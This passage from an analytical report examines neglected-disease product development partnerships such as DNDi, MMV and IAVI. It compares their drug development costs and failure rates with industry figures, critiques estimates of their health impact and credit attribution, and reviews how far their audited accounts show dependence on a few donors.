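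The Sudan virus vaccine supports this argument. Merck donated the candidate to IAVI, according to Clinical Trials Arena. When Uganda declared an outbreak in January 2025, doses were ready, and a trial began within days. The outbreak was too small to show whether the vaccine worked. But a shared platform doesn't guarantee success. Merck and IAVI also used rVSV for a COVID-19 vaccine, which they abandoned in January 2021 because it produced a weak immune response.

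In 2026, Bundibugyo virus, another cause of Ebola disease, spread through the DRC, and no vaccine against it existed. IAVI (2026) announced in June that it would develop an rVSV candidate, which the WHO had named as the most promising option. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds outbreak vaccines, gave IAVI an initial $3.2 million, according to Nation Thailand's *CEPI allocates about US$60 million for Bundibugyo Ebola vaccines*. CEPI was to give Moderna up to $50 million for a competing vaccine.

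IAVI relied on Hilleman Laboratories in Singapore to make the doses, using starting material that IAVI would supply. In July CEPI (2026) promised Hilleman up to $8.5 million. Manufacturing Chemist's *Merck-backed Ebola vaccine moves towards clinical manufacturing* reported that tens of thousands of doses might be ready by the end of 2026.

By then other vaccines had moved ahead. In November WHO experts recommended the Moderna vaccine and one from the University of Oxford for a large trial in the DRC (Gavi, *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?*). The first volunteers received the Oxford vaccine on 30 November, when the country had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). Oxford's partner, the Serum Institute of India, had already made about 620,000 doses.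 IAVI's experience with rVSV had given it a strong candidate, but its rivals had more money or the backing of a large manufacturer.

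## Studies of cost, speed and failure rates

A partnership's cost per successful drug depends on how much it spends on a candidate at each stage and on how many candidates fail. Three studies, published in 2005, 2019 and 2021, give figures that allow some comparison with drug companies. They have a fair amount of information on spending, less on speed and very little on failures.

### The portfolio of 2004

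The earliest figures come from Moran's article, which summarised *The new landscape of neglected disease drug development* (Moran, Ropars and colleagues, 2005), a study funded by the Wellcome Trust. At the end of 2004, partnerships ran 47 of the 63 drug projects under way, or three-quarters. Nearly a third of the 47 were in clinical trials, including six in Phase III by Moran's corrected count, and two more drugs were awaiting registration.

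The partnerships spent $112 million on drug development between 2000 and 2004, including the cost of failures but excluding the WHO research programme, which had no figures to give. A press release, Newswise's *Attention for neglected diseases*, compared this sum, spread over 46 projects, with the roughly $400 million that a company spends to bring one drug to market. But the $400 million covers everything up to approval, while most of the 46 projects were unfinished and only about ten had reached human trials. Most of the cost of developing a drug comes from the later trials, so the average of $2.4 million per project mainly reflects the projects' early stage.

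Moran's best example of low costs has the same weakness. MMV took arterolane, a synthetic malaria drug, from early discovery into Phase I for $11.5 million, but later dropped it.

Moran also forecast that, at standard failure rates, the partnerships' existing projects would yield six or seven new drugs within five years. By the end of 2009 at least five had reached patients: paromomycin for leishmaniasis, DNDi's two malaria combinations, NECT for sleeping sickness and Coartem Dispersible. That was close to her forecast, but all five reused old drugs. Moran had classed 49% of the partnerships' projects as "breakthrough" research on new kinds of compound, and had warned that such projects fail more often than others.

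Moran found that partnerships matched or beat industry averages for speed and were clearly faster than public bodies working alone. The comparison mostly covered early stages of development, since MMV was then five years old and DNDi less than two.

### What DNDi spends on a drug

By 2019 fexinidazole had cost DNDi EUR 55 million: 7.2 million for discovery and preclinical work, 4.4 million for Phase I, and 43.8 million for everything from Phase II to registration. DNDi expected acoziborole to cost about the same, EUR 58 million, but with 22.6 million going on the early stages, because it had to pay chemists to develop the drug, whereas Hoechst had already made fexinidazole. Reworking existing drugs cost far less, from EUR 3 million for children's benznidazole to EUR 18 million for a four-in-one HIV treatment for children.

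These sums exclude in-kind contributions. Adding them at DNDi's average of 12.5% of spending would bring the cost of fexinidazole to about EUR 62 million, though the real contribution varies a great deal between projects. The sums also exclude studies after approval and any payment for the compound itself. DNDi reasons that a molecule has almost no commercial value as a treatment for a neglected disease, so a company gives up little by sharing it. That is a fair measure of the company's sacrifice, but it leaves out the money spent on Hoechst's chemistry.

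The figure for acoziborole was a projection, made before the WHO's advisers asked for a further trial in 1,200 people. DNDi's *Transparency of R&D costs* still lists the drug as in late-stage development and gives the 2019 cost ranges. DNDi's estimates have risen before. *An Innovative Approach to R&D for neglected patients* (2014) estimated that a new chemical entity would cost EUR 30 to 40 million, excluding the cost of failures.

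DNDi hired the consultants Arthur D. Little to check its cost figures. They estimated that contract research companies would charge EUR 34 to 62 million for similar Phase II and III trials, compared with DNDi's EUR 30 to 45 million. The contractors' prices include a 15% mark-up but leave out the cost of managing the whole project, which DNDi's figures include. DNDi therefore seems to pay roughly the going rate.

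### Adding the failures

DNDi had brought too few new molecules through development to calculate its own failure rate, so it used the success rates for each stage from *Virtual drug discovery and development for neglected diseases through public–private partnerships* (Nwaka and Ridley, 2003). The last column below is calculated from those rates.

| Stage | Share that succeed | Projects that must enter the stage for one approved drug |
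|---|---|---|
| Early discovery | 30% | 78 |
| Lead identification | 65% | 24 |
| Lead optimisation | 55% | 15 |
| Preclinical | 55% | 8.4 |
| Phase I | 70% | 4.6 |
| Phase II | 50% | 3.2 |
| Phase III | 65% | 1.6 |
| Registration | 95% | 1.05 |

A project's chance of getting all the way from early discovery to approval is the product of the eight rates:

0.30 × 0.65 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.65 × 0.95 ≈ 0.013, or 1 in 78

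For a candidate that has reached human trials, only the last four rates matter:

0.70 × 0.50 × 0.65 × 0.95 ≈ 0.22, or about 1 in 5

Most failures happen early, when a project has cost little. A Phase III failure is rarer but can waste tens of millions.

With these rates, DNDi estimated that a new chemical entity costs it EUR 60 to 190 million, including failures. The lower figure is hard to reproduce. DNDi's cheapest case is EUR 4 million for Phase I and EUR 30 million for Phase II to registration. One approved drug requires 4.6 candidates in Phase I, which comes to EUR 18.5 million. Even if the whole EUR 30 million were spent on Phase III, which only 1.6 candidates need to enter, that stage would cost EUR 48.6 million. The total is EUR 67 million before any discovery or preclinical work, so EUR 60 million looks more like the cost of a lucky programme than an average one. Fexinidazole was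 lucky, since DNDi reports far fewer failures than usual in developing it. DNDi's leishmaniasis projects have failed at closer to the normal rate.

The rates DNDi borrowed are assumptions, since most partnerships were only a few years old in 2003 and could not have had much of a record to measure. They are similar to newer industry figures, though. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) used published success rates that give an anti-infective drug (one against bacteria, viruses, fungi or parasites) a 23% chance of getting from Phase I to approval, compared with 22% under DNDi's rates. The figure for drugs of all kinds is only 12%, so DNDi was right not to use the general average.

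Partnerships' success rate with anti-infectives could be higher or lower than companies'. Companies abandon some good candidates for commercial reasons. DNDi says it never does, which should raise its success rate. But scientists often understand neglected diseases less well than other diseases, which should lower it.

### A comparison across organisations

*Non-commercial pharmaceutical R&D* (Vieira, Kimmitt and Moon, 2021) makes the broadest comparison. The researchers wrote to 48 nonprofit and public developers, including all 16 partnerships they had identified. Thirteen took part, 12 declined and 23 did not reply. The researchers obtained figures, some of which had already been published, from eight organisations.

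Their benchmark was the Portfolio-to-Impact model, a planning tool that a WHO-based research programme and Duke University developed from records of more than 25,000 candidates. The records do not separate companies from nonprofits, but Vieira and colleagues assumed that nearly all came from companies. They classed new chemical entities as "simple" if they act on a proven target or in a known way, and "complex" otherwise.

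| Average cost per candidate | Simple, nonprofit (candidates) | Simple, benchmark | Complex, nonprofit (candidates) | Complex, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | $10.0 million (4) | $5.0 million | $6.8 million (8) | $10.0 million |
| Phase I | $5.3 million (3) | $2.2 million | $2.2 million (6) | $7.4 million |
| Phase II | $4.6 million (3) | $5.8 million | $12.6 million (4) | $6.4 million |
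| Phase III | $28.9 million (2) | $32.8 million | $26.0 million (4) | $36.1 million |

The nonprofits' total costs were 13% above the benchmark for simple drugs and 8% below it for complex ones. These totals appear to include the cost of getting approval ($2.9 million for simple drugs and $6.2 million for complex ones), which the benchmark leaves out. Without that cost, the totals would be about 7% above the benchmark for simple drugs and 19% below it for complex ones.

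Neither version is precise to within ten per cent, because the Phase III figure for simple drugs rests on two candidates. Spending on individual phases also differs from the benchmark more than the totals do. For complex drugs, nonprofits spent twice the benchmark on Phase II and less than the benchmark on Phase III, perhaps because several combined the two phases in one trial, as DNDi did with acoziborole. The organisations reported many of the numbers themselves, and those with embarrassingly high costs had less reason to take part.

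Development times were also close to the benchmark, at 9.7 years against 10.9 for simple drugs and 10.9 against 11.1 for complex ones. The samples were even smaller. For simple drugs, there were two candidates in the preclinical stage, three each in Phases I and II, and two in Phase III. For complex drugs, there was one in the preclinical stage, six in Phase I, four in Phase II and one in Phase III.

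The people Vieira and colleagues interviewed named seven things that make nonprofit development slower, including waits for funding, slow decisions and long negotiations over access to compounds, and nothing that makes it faster. This may still be consistent with the finding of equal speed. The researchers calculated the time for each phase from the average length of its trials, then added the phases together, so a year spent looking for money between two trials would not be counted. Their summary of the times also leaves out products with trials still running, which probably removes some of the slowest. The evidence for equal speed is therefore weaker than the evidence for equal cost.

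### Industry's headline figures

Advocates for partnerships often claim much more than parity with companies. Keeping the Promise's *PDPs Develop Cost-Effective Medical Innovations with High Returns on Investment* (2023) compares DNDi's EUR 60 to 190 million with a private-sector figure of EUR 1.2 billion and concludes that partnerships consistently develop products for less than companies do. The claim of consistency is based on one organisation's estimate, which uses failure rates taken from other sources.

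The EUR 1.2 billion figure comes from a 2016 study by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. The study's headline estimate was $2.6 billion, but the advocates seem to have used only the part that was actual spending, which excludes the cost of capital. Cost of capital made up about half of the center's older estimate of $802 million.

Even the spending figures are for a different kind of drug than the partnerships develop. The 2016 study covered 106 drugs from ten multinational companies. Many such drugs treat long-term conditions in rich countries, where good treatments already exist and a company may need thousands of patients to show a small improvement.

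Sertkaya and colleagues report anti-infectives separately, which allows a closer comparison. They used prices from thousands of clinical trial contracts, whereas most earlier researchers had relied on companies' own totals. The table converts DNDi's figures at $1.12 to the euro, the rate Vieira and colleagues used.

| Estimate | Includes failures? | Includes cost of capital? | Cost per approved drug |
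|---|---|---|---|
| DNDi, fexinidazole | No | No | $62 million |
| Sertkaya and colleagues, anti-infectives up to approval | No | No | $79 million |
| DNDi, new chemical entities | Yes, at borrowed rates | No | $67–213 million |
| Sertkaya and colleagues, anti-infectives up to approval | Yes | No | $220 million |
| Sertkaya and colleagues, anti-infectives with later studies | Yes | Yes | $379 million |
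| Sertkaya and colleagues, all drugs with later studies | Yes | Yes | $879 million |

Most of the cost gap between DNDi and industry disappears when the figures cover the same expenses. The industry estimate for developing an anti-infective up to approval, which includes failures but excludes the cost of capital, is just above the top of DNDi's range. Fexinidazole cost about a fifth less than the average successful anti-infective, and in-kind help might account for half of that difference.

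Average costs can also mislead, because a few very expensive drugs raise them. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) covers 268 American-listed drug developers. After adjusting for failures and the cost of capital, it puts the mean cost of a new drug at $1.31 billion but the median at $708 million. It also finds that the 20 firms doing the most research spent 27% less on average for each month a patient was in a trial. If size lowers costs, small partnerships are at a disadvantage.

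### Small trials, not cheap ones

The most detailed evidence on nonprofit costs comes from a single trial. Médecins Sans Frontières ran TB-PRACTECAL to test new treatments for drug-resistant tuberculosis that included pretomanid, the compound the TB Alliance had taken over as PA-824. The best combination succeeded in 88% of patients, compared with 59% on the standard treatment. In *Cost analysis of the TB-PRACTECAL clinical trial on novel tuberculosis treatment regimens* (Gotham, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a team mostly from Médecins Sans Frontières reviewed 3,483 expenses in the trial's accounts and found that it cost EUR 33.9 million, or EUR 61,460 for each of its 552 patients in Belarus, South Africa and Uzbekistan.

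TB-PRACTECAL cost about $69,000 per patient. Sertkaya and colleagues' averages for industry trials of anti-infectives are $59,000 per patient in Phase II and $30,000 in Phase III. TB-PRACTECAL combined the two phases and followed patients for two years, which adds to the cost of any trial. Médecins Sans Frontières also had to buy generators, air filters and laboratory equipment that a hospital in a rich country would already own. It spent EUR 2.3 million on medicines, which companies usually supply free for their own trials. The most expensive site, in western Uzbekistan, cost more than twice as much per patient as the cheapest, in Minsk. Gotham and colleagues attribute such differences to how much equipment and staff each site already had.

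Fexinidazole's trials were no cheaper per patient than a company's. DNDi spent EUR 43.8 million from Phase II to registration, and 749 patients took part in the three studies, which comes to about EUR 58,000 per patient, including regulatory paperwork. DNDi saved money by needing fewer patients. Sertkaya and colleagues' figures imply that a company enrols around 1,800 people in Phases II and III for an approved anti-infective.

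DNDi says its trials are small partly because existing treatments are so poor that a large improvement shows up in a small group. For sleeping sickness, there were also few other patients to enrol. Neither reason applies to malaria. Novartis and MMV tested GanLum on 1,688 people in Phase III alone, so a malaria drug is unlikely to cost as little to develop as fexinidazole did.

### Why the cost per success is unknown

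The available data suggest that partnerships and companies spend roughly the same to take a similar candidate through a given phase. We can't tell from these data which spends less per success, because that depends on failure rates, and Vieira and colleagues could not get usable figures for those.

Failure rates strongly affect the cost of each approved drug. If a partnership spends EUR 5 million per candidate on Phase I, EUR 12.5 million on Phase II and EUR 25 million on Phase III, its trials would cost EUR 104 million per approved drug at the success rates DNDi borrowed. If only 25% of its candidates passed Phase II instead of 50%, that figure would rise to EUR 168 million. DNDi's E1224 and MMV's attempt at a single-dose cure with artefenomel both failed in Phase II.

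No partnership has had enough candidates to estimate its success rate precisely from its own records. If ten candidates entered Phase I and two won approval, the observed success rate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

Pooling the records of all the partnerships would help, but they have no common way of counting successes and failures. Fexinidazole succeeded against sleeping sickness and failed against Chagas disease, so it could count as one success or as a success and a failure. Arterolane failed for MMV but became a Ranbaxy product. Some of the managers Vieira and colleagues interviewed also objected to treating a high failure rate as a bad result. A partnership that stops weak candidates in the laboratory or in Phase I will record more failures than one that keeps developing them, but it may well spend less on each drug that works.

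## Estimates of health impact and of what would have happened anyway

To estimate a partnership's health impact, researchers usually multiply three numbers: how many people received its products, how much better they did than they would have on the older treatment, and what share of the improvement the partnership deserves credit for. Sales records give a fair estimate of the first and clinical trials of the second, but the third is mostly a matter of judgement.

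### From vials to lives

The most detailed estimate for a single partnership comes from Christen, Audibert and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the impact of global research and development investment*, and covers MMV from 2000 to 2023. One of the products is injectable artesunate, a hospital treatment for severe malaria. For an invented order of 600,000 vials, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Each patient needs six vials, so the order could treat 100,000 people.
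2. Hospitals waste 5% of the vials, which leaves enough for 95,000.
3. Only 68% of the treatments properly reach someone with severe malaria, or 64,600 people.
4. If all of them are children, 10% would have died on quinine, the older drug. That is 6,460 deaths.
5. Artesunate cuts a child's risk of death by 24% compared with quinine, so the order saves about 1,550 lives.

Christen and colleagues estimate that MMV's products together averted 1.6 million deaths and added 87 million healthy years of life. They compared most of the drugs with an older treatment, but for two, a seasonal preventive treatment for children and an artesunate suppository, they assumed that patients would otherwise have received nothing.

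Christen and colleagues then converted healthy years into money. Economists estimate the "value of a statistical life" from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. Christen and colleagues took the American value and lowered it for poorer countries, using a number called the income elasticity. For a country with a thirtieth of American income, an elasticity of 1.2 gives a value of 1/59 of the American figure, and an elasticity of 1.5 gives 1/164.

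The estimated benefits were $12.99 for every dollar spent with an elasticity of 1.2, but only $3.84 with an elasticity of 1.5. The published uncertainty range, $12.92 to $13.06, is narrow because it covers only uncertainty in the costs of drugs and health care.

Christen and colleagues describe the $13 as the return on each dollar invested in MMV, but they divide the benefits by MMV's funding plus the cost of delivering the drugs. Delivery cost $18.8 billion over the period (the $785 million in the article's summary is a yearly average), compared with $2.3 billion for MMV. The $13 is therefore closer to the return on each dollar spent on MMV and delivery together. Discounting the article's yearly figures at its own rate of 3% gives about $11. Subtracting delivery costs from the benefits instead gives about $79 for each dollar that MMV received, using the same figures. Neither calculation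 includes what Novartis and other companies spent themselves.

Céline Audibert works for MMV, and another researcher on the study works for the British foreign ministry, which funds MMV. The researchers report no outside funding and have published their code. They counted only drugs that manufacturers had sold by 2023, which makes their estimate more cautious than most.

### A return of 405 to 1

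*The Impact of Global Health R&D* (2024), by Policy Cures Research (now Impact Global Health), gives a much larger figure, estimating that every dollar spent on neglected-disease research returns $405 to society. The Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and Open Philanthropy supported the project, and Gates and Wellcome are also major funders of the research it assessed.

The estimate covers all neglected-disease research, including vaccines from large companies, so it doesn't show the impact of partnerships alone. It also runs to 2040, and more than 70% of the benefit has yet to happen. Some of the benefit depends on 182 products that the group expects developers to launch by then. The return so far is $112 per dollar, according to ITEdgeNews' *Policy Cures Research release new data on the impact of global health*.

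The group counted costs fairly fully up to 2022, including basic research and failed products. For later years it counted only the cost of completing the products it expects to succeed. It attributes the high return to the large amount of health gained, 2.83 billion healthy years, but the return also depends on the monetary value it assigned to each year.

| | Christen and colleagues | Policy Cures Research |
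|---|---|---|
| What it covers | MMV's products | All products for neglected diseases |
| Years of benefit | 2000–2023 | 2000–2040 |
| Healthy years gained | 87 million | 2.83 billion |
| Average value of a healthy year | About $2,800 | About $17,600 |
| Benefits divided by | MMV's funding and delivery costs | Research costs |
| Return per dollar | $13 | $405 |

The table's values for a healthy year are each study's total benefit divided by the years gained. If a healthy year were valued at $2,800, the 2.83 billion healthy years would be worth about $8 trillion, or $65 for each dollar of the $123 billion spent on research. That is still an excellent return, but it is less than half the headline figure.

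Forecasts of this kind also assume that health systems will adopt new products on schedule. Nekkab, Lana and colleagues (2021), in *Estimated impact of tafenoquine for Plasmodium vivax control and elimination in Brazil*, modelled a rollout of MMV's drug for preventing malaria relapses starting in 2021, but Brazil did not adopt the drug nationally until 2023.

### The partnerships' own claims

Twelve partnerships, including DNDi, MMV and IAVI, jointly reported 66 new products since 2010 in *Keeping the Promise* (2021), compared with nine in the decade before. They said the new products had reached more than 2.4 billion people. By 2023 the count had risen to nearly 80.

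The number of people "reached" is a weak measure of health impact because it counts a person who takes a quick malaria test the same as one whom a new drug saves from sleeping sickness. It also doesn't show how many people would otherwise have received an older product that worked nearly as well. The partnerships also described their products as "critical innovation and solutions that would otherwise not exist". That may be true of some of the products, but the report's summary gives no evidence for it.

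The 2023 update from Keeping the Promise gives three examples of economic benefits, and only one concerns a partnership's product. Governments could save up to $740 million a year by switching to the TB Alliance's shorter treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis. The other two are the effect of malaria spending on economic growth and the wages people would keep if neglected tropical diseases ended. These two show why the diseases matter, but they don't measure the benefit of partnerships' products alone, because much of the malaria spending goes on things like mosquito nets and ending a disease takes far more than a new drug.

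### What donors' evaluators found

Governments that fund partnerships have hired outside evaluators, who are more critical. Britain and Germany commissioned *Evaluation of the Product Development Partnerships (PDP) funding activities* (Boulton, Meredith and colleagues, 2015), which reviewed DNDi, the diagnostics partnership FIND and the European Vaccine Initiative. The evaluators read documents and interviewed staff, board members, funders and companies.

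They concluded that DNDi's medicines had considerably reduced illness and death, but called its first six treatments "low-hanging fruit" because all of them reused existing drugs. They also doubted that anyone could measure health impact well. Countries with these diseases often have poor records of who falls ill and who dies. The number of treatments delivered is often the only reliable figure, and it does not show whether patients used them properly. When health improves, a new drug is usually only one of the causes.

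The Dutch government commissioned a later review of six partnerships, to which it had given about EUR 100 million between 2015 and 2021. In *Evaluation PDP III Fund 2015-2021*, Spit, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) used contribution analysis, which involves writing down each step by which the money is supposed to produce results, looking for evidence that the step happened, and considering other explanations. They acknowledge that the method cannot establish what would have happened without the money.

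They found that twelve products had reached the market, but that companies had not made the expected increase in their investment in the partnerships' work. They also criticised the Dutch fund for concentrating on development and paying too little attention to whether patients could get the products.

The review has weaknesses, most of which Spit and colleagues point out. They had about five weeks to collect data, and the ministry and the partnerships helped them find people to interview, though they added some independent experts. They also repeated the partnerships' figure of 2.4 billion people. They concluded that partnerships are more cost-effective than companies based on the same uneven comparison with industry's headline figures that the partnerships make.

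Dutch money covered only about 3% of MMV's spending and 10% of spending by the International Partnership for Microbicides, which develops HIV prevention for women. The twelve products would probably have reached the market without this money, perhaps later. The review provides useful evidence that the partnerships did roughly what they had promised, but little evidence of how much difference the Dutch grants made.

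### Who deserves the credit

Christen and colleagues gave MMV all the credit for the health gains in their main estimate. But comparing artesunate with quinine doesn't show what would have happened without MMV, only how much better artesunate is. Chinese scientists had developed artesunate decades earlier, and university researchers ran the large trials that showed its advantage over quinine. MMV helped a Chinese manufacturer meet the WHO's quality standards, which allowed international agencies to buy the injection. The manufacturer might have met them alone or with another funder's help, but probably not as soon.

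Without MMV, then, many products would realistically have been delayed. The yearly figures in the MMV study allow a rough calculation. If every product had come into use two years later without MMV and then spread at the same pace, the products would still have averted 1.14 million deaths by 2023, so MMV would deserve credit for the other 450,000. With a five-year delay, its share would be about 1.03 million. MMV deserves credit for the full 1.6 million only if nobody else would have supplied any of the products by 2023.

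How long a product would have been delayed without a partnership varies by product. A long delay is plausible for fexinidazole, which had long been neglected, and a shorter one for the children's version of Coartem, a drug Novartis already owned.

Even when an estimate uses the right delay, several organisations can claim to have saved the same lives. A company makes the drug, an agency such as the Global Fund buys it, and a nurse gives it to a child. If the child would have died had any one of them been missing, each can truthfully claim to have saved the child. But a government that adds up the claims of everyone it funds will count that child several times. For example, the MMV study includes two malaria combinations that DNDi developed and later handed over, and DNDi counts both among its own 17 treatments.

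One solution is to divide the credit in proportion to spending. MMV's funding was 11% of the combined cost of MMV and delivery, which would give it about 170,000 of the 1.6 million deaths averted. This prevents double counting but is arbitrary, because a cheap step can be the one that nobody else would have taken. A donor deciding on the next grant needs to know instead what would change if it kept the money, and none of these studies estimates that.

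### Tafenoquine, approved but little used

By 2023, 16 MMV-supported products were on the market, but only 12 had any sales. Tafenoquine, the single-dose drug to prevent relapses of vivax malaria, was one of the twelve successes in the Dutch review, but it is not among the products whose health gains Christen and colleagues modelled.

Many patients stop taking the older 14-day treatment, primaquine, when they feel better. Tafenoquine avoids that problem, but it stays in the body for weeks, so a doctor cannot stop the treatment if the drug starts to destroy red blood cells. The G6PD test therefore has to measure how active the enzyme is, and only patients with at least 70% of normal activity can take tafenoquine.

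Thailand took more than four years to move tafenoquine from registration to routine use, even though its government wanted the drug. *Thailand's Experience with Tafenoquine* describes the rollout, which is run by the health ministry department where Luang-on, Sudathip and colleagues (2026) work. In March 2020, Thailand became the first country in Asia to register the drug. The ministry then wanted evidence from ordinary clinics, and a pilot study of 187 patients ran from May 2022 to September 2023. Staff tested every patient and chose the right drug each time. Training began in late 2023, and the first patient in the routine programme took tafenoquine on 12 June 2024.

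By November 2025, 28 hospitals had treated 782 patients. Some doctors still hesitated to prescribe an unfamiliar drug. Neither tafenoquine nor the enzyme test was on Thailand's list of essential medicines, which makes long-term funding less secure. The programme had recorded no serious side effects from the drug, but only 17% of patients came to all five follow-up visits, so it could have missed some.

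Tafenoquine is approved for use only with chloroquine, because it worked poorly alongside an artemisinin combination in an Indonesian trial. *Moving towards high-dose primaquine or single-dose tafenoquine for Plasmodium vivax treatment* (Dysoley, Cassidy-Seyoum and colleagues, 2026) reports that this restriction rules the drug out in 14 of the 41 countries with vivax malaria. The WHO (2025) recommends tafenoquine only in South America. MESA's *WHO guidelines for malaria (September 2026)* (2026) lists four changes in the guidelines' latest revision, none of them about tafenoquine.

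Newer evidence casts doubt on the chloroquine rule. In the Cambodian part of the EFFORT trial, patients took tafenoquine with a different artemisinin combination. After six months, malaria had returned in 15.6% of them, compared with 27.3% of those on the standard low dose of primaquine and 18.4% of those on a high dose. Cambodian officials heard the results in March 2025 and wanted to use tafenoquine, but they would have had to either switch back to chloroquine or use tafenoquine outside its approved terms. Using it that way raised the questions of who would be responsible for any harm and how the government would buy the drug.

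A preliminary analysis of EFFORT suggested that tafenoquine would save money in most places by preventing relapses, but it left out the cost of introducing the drug. The officials asked for figures on training, transport and follow-up. Cambodia had recorded only eight malaria cases so far that year, which made a new system harder to justify.

Meanwhile, treatment with primaquine, the older alternative to tafenoquine, has improved. In an Indian trial of 400 patients, a seven-day course worked as well as the usual 14 days, and 8% of patients missed a dose, compared with 20% on the longer course (Infectious Diseases Data Observatory's *Seven day primaquine treatment for P. vivax malaria in India* (2026)). Where health workers can help patients finish the seven-day course, tafenoquine prevents fewer additional relapses than its developers could have expected when the standard course took 14 days.

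## What the accounts show about dependence on donors

DNDi allows six to fifteen years to develop a new drug, but the grants that pay for the work usually last two to five years. A partnership therefore has to persuade donors to renew their funding several times before it finishes a single project. Audited accounts are good evidence of how well partnerships manage this, because outside accountants check them and the partnerships have to report their bad years.

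### Who pays for the field

In 2023 funders spent $4.17 billion on research into neglected diseases, according to Impact Global Health's annual survey, *Smart Decisions* (2025). Governments provided 63%, their lowest share since the survey began in 2007. Philanthropic donors gave $929 million, or 22%, and companies provided most of the rest. Impact Global Health also reports that the Gates Foundation gave 83% of the philanthropic money. That is about $770 million, or 18% of total funding.

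Total funding was nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak, mostly because it had not kept up with inflation. Cuts since then have been sharper. Donor governments' funding for HIV programmes in poorer countries fell by a quarter, or $2.1 billion, in 2025, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV Dropped by $2.1 Billion in 2025* (2026). Those programmes mainly provide treatment and prevention, but several governments fund partnerships from the same aid budgets.

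The three partnerships receive only a small part of the field's research money. DNDi and IAVI together took in about $190 million in 2024, and MMV has averaged roughly $100 million a year since 2000. These amounts add up to about 7% of what the field received in 2023.

The Gates Foundation plans to close in 2045. In February 2026 its chief executive, Mark Suzman, set out an agenda for the remaining years in a press release carried by allAfrica, *As Global Health Faces Reversal in Progress* (2026). Twenty years' notice is long for a donor, but developing a drug can take nearly as long. Acoziborole took 17 years from the first promising compound to its first national approval. A similar project that started in 2029 would win approval in 2046, after the field's largest private donor had closed.

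### DNDi and the 25% rule

DNDi's income fell from EUR 57.1 million in 2024 to EUR 48.5 million in 2025, and its spending fell from EUR 65.7 million to EUR 52.9 million. Spending on research and access to treatments fell by 23%. In its 2025 accounts, DNDi puts "donor exit" first among its key risks. It says donors are moving towards health security and technology and losing interest in partnerships and neglected diseases.

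| DNDi's income, EUR million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and international bodies, core funding | 13.3 | 14.1 |
| Governments and international bodies, tied to projects | 27.3 | 16.9 |
| Other donors, core funding | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Other donors, tied to projects | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| Payments from partners and other income | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| **Total** | **57.1** | **48.5** |

The whole fall in income came from tied government grants. Part of it reflects how DNDi records grants rather than donors leaving. DNDi counts a grant as income when it meets the agreed milestones, so income falls when a trial ends or slows down. Four five-year grants ended in 2025.

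Money promised for later years is a better guide to donors' intentions than current income. At the end of 2025, donors had committed EUR 93 million that DNDi had not yet used, about two years of contributions at the 2025 rate. With payments due from partners and some of DNDi's own reserves, the total was EUR 115 million, down from EUR 130 million a year earlier. Donors are pulling back, but more slowly than the income figures suggest.

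DNDi's main protection is a rule that no donor should provide more than 25% of its funding. Britain, its largest donor, has supplied 22% of all contributions and commitments since 2003, and 19% of income in 2025. The Gates Foundation is next with 15% of the long-run total, followed by Médecins Sans Frontières with 11%. These shares are all within the limit, although a donor could have exceeded it in individual years.

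The rule is less reassuring for individual projects. In 2025 the Gates Foundation paid for half of DNDi's work on acoziborole. The NIH paid for almost all of one programme to find antiviral drugs and has committed nothing for later years. The Gates Foundation also cut a grant for research on river blindness and related worm diseases from $8.2 million to $2 million. The cut is small for DNDi as a whole, but DNDi spent only EUR 2.3 million on all its worm projects that year.

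The rule also relies on donors making their decisions separately. Ten donors who each give 10% offer little protection if they all respond to the same pressures. Governments and international bodies provided 64% of DNDi's income in 2025, while many governments were cutting aid. Dumiak and Abboud report that Britain was reducing its aid budget by billions.

### Why core funding matters

Suppose a donor gives a partnership EUR 10 million for a Chagas drug, and the drug fails after the partnership has spent EUR 4 million. If the grant is tied to that drug, the partnership has to return the remaining EUR 6 million or ask the donor's permission to use it elsewhere. The managers may order one more study of the failing drug to avoid losing the money. Meanwhile, a good leishmaniasis candidate may be waiting for a Phase II trial. If the grant is core funding, the managers can stop the Chagas project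 and start the leishmaniasis trial the next month.

Core funding made up 38% of what DNDi's donors gave in 2025, up from 30% in 2024, mostly because DNDi lost tied grants. Britain provided about a fifth of DNDi's income, which is below the 25% limit, but it supplied 55% of the core funding. If Britain left, DNDi would lose more than half of the money it can move freely.

In practice, DNDi uses little of this money to switch between candidates. Only 24% of the British contribution went to specific research projects in 2025, mostly in early drug discovery. The rest paid for regional offices, scientific coordination, regulatory and safety experts, policy work, fundraising and management. Donors who fund a trial rarely want to pay for the office that organises it, so core funding from other donors has to cover it. A partnership can therefore have a fair amount of core funding and still have little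 to spare for a promising new compound.

DNDi's attempt to buy an office shows the drawback of gifts tied to one purpose. An anonymous foundation had given it money for permanent premises in Geneva, but the property development fell through in September 2025. DNDi lost EUR 0.8 million on the deal, and the donor allowed it to deduct the loss from the gift. About EUR 10 million remained at the end of the year, which DNDi can use only for premises, even though it had just cut its research spending.

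### IAVI and MMV

IAVI relied far more heavily on one donor. The US government provided about 47% of IAVI's revenue in 2024, or $61.6 million, according to its *Audit Report on the Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). A private foundation, which the auditors do not name, provided another $35 million, or 26%, bringing the two donors' combined share to almost three-quarters.

The foundation's influence was greater than its share suggests. At the end of 2024, donors had promised $108 million on conditions that IAVI had not yet met, and $78 million of this was from the foundation. The foundation would pay only if it approved IAVI's progress, and it could ask for unspent money back. This arrangement resembles a venture investor's funding rounds, except that the foundation owns no part of IAVI.

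MMV also seems to depend heavily on one donor. In November 2024 the Gates Foundation awarded it $180 million over 59 months to develop malaria drugs, according to the foundation's *MMV Medicines for Malaria Venture* (2024). That is about $37 million a year if spread evenly. MMV would need an annual income of $146 million to keep this grant within a 25% limit, but its long-run average is about $100 million.

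| Partnership and period | Income | Largest donor | Largest donor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNDi, 2025 | EUR 48.5 million | British government | 19% |
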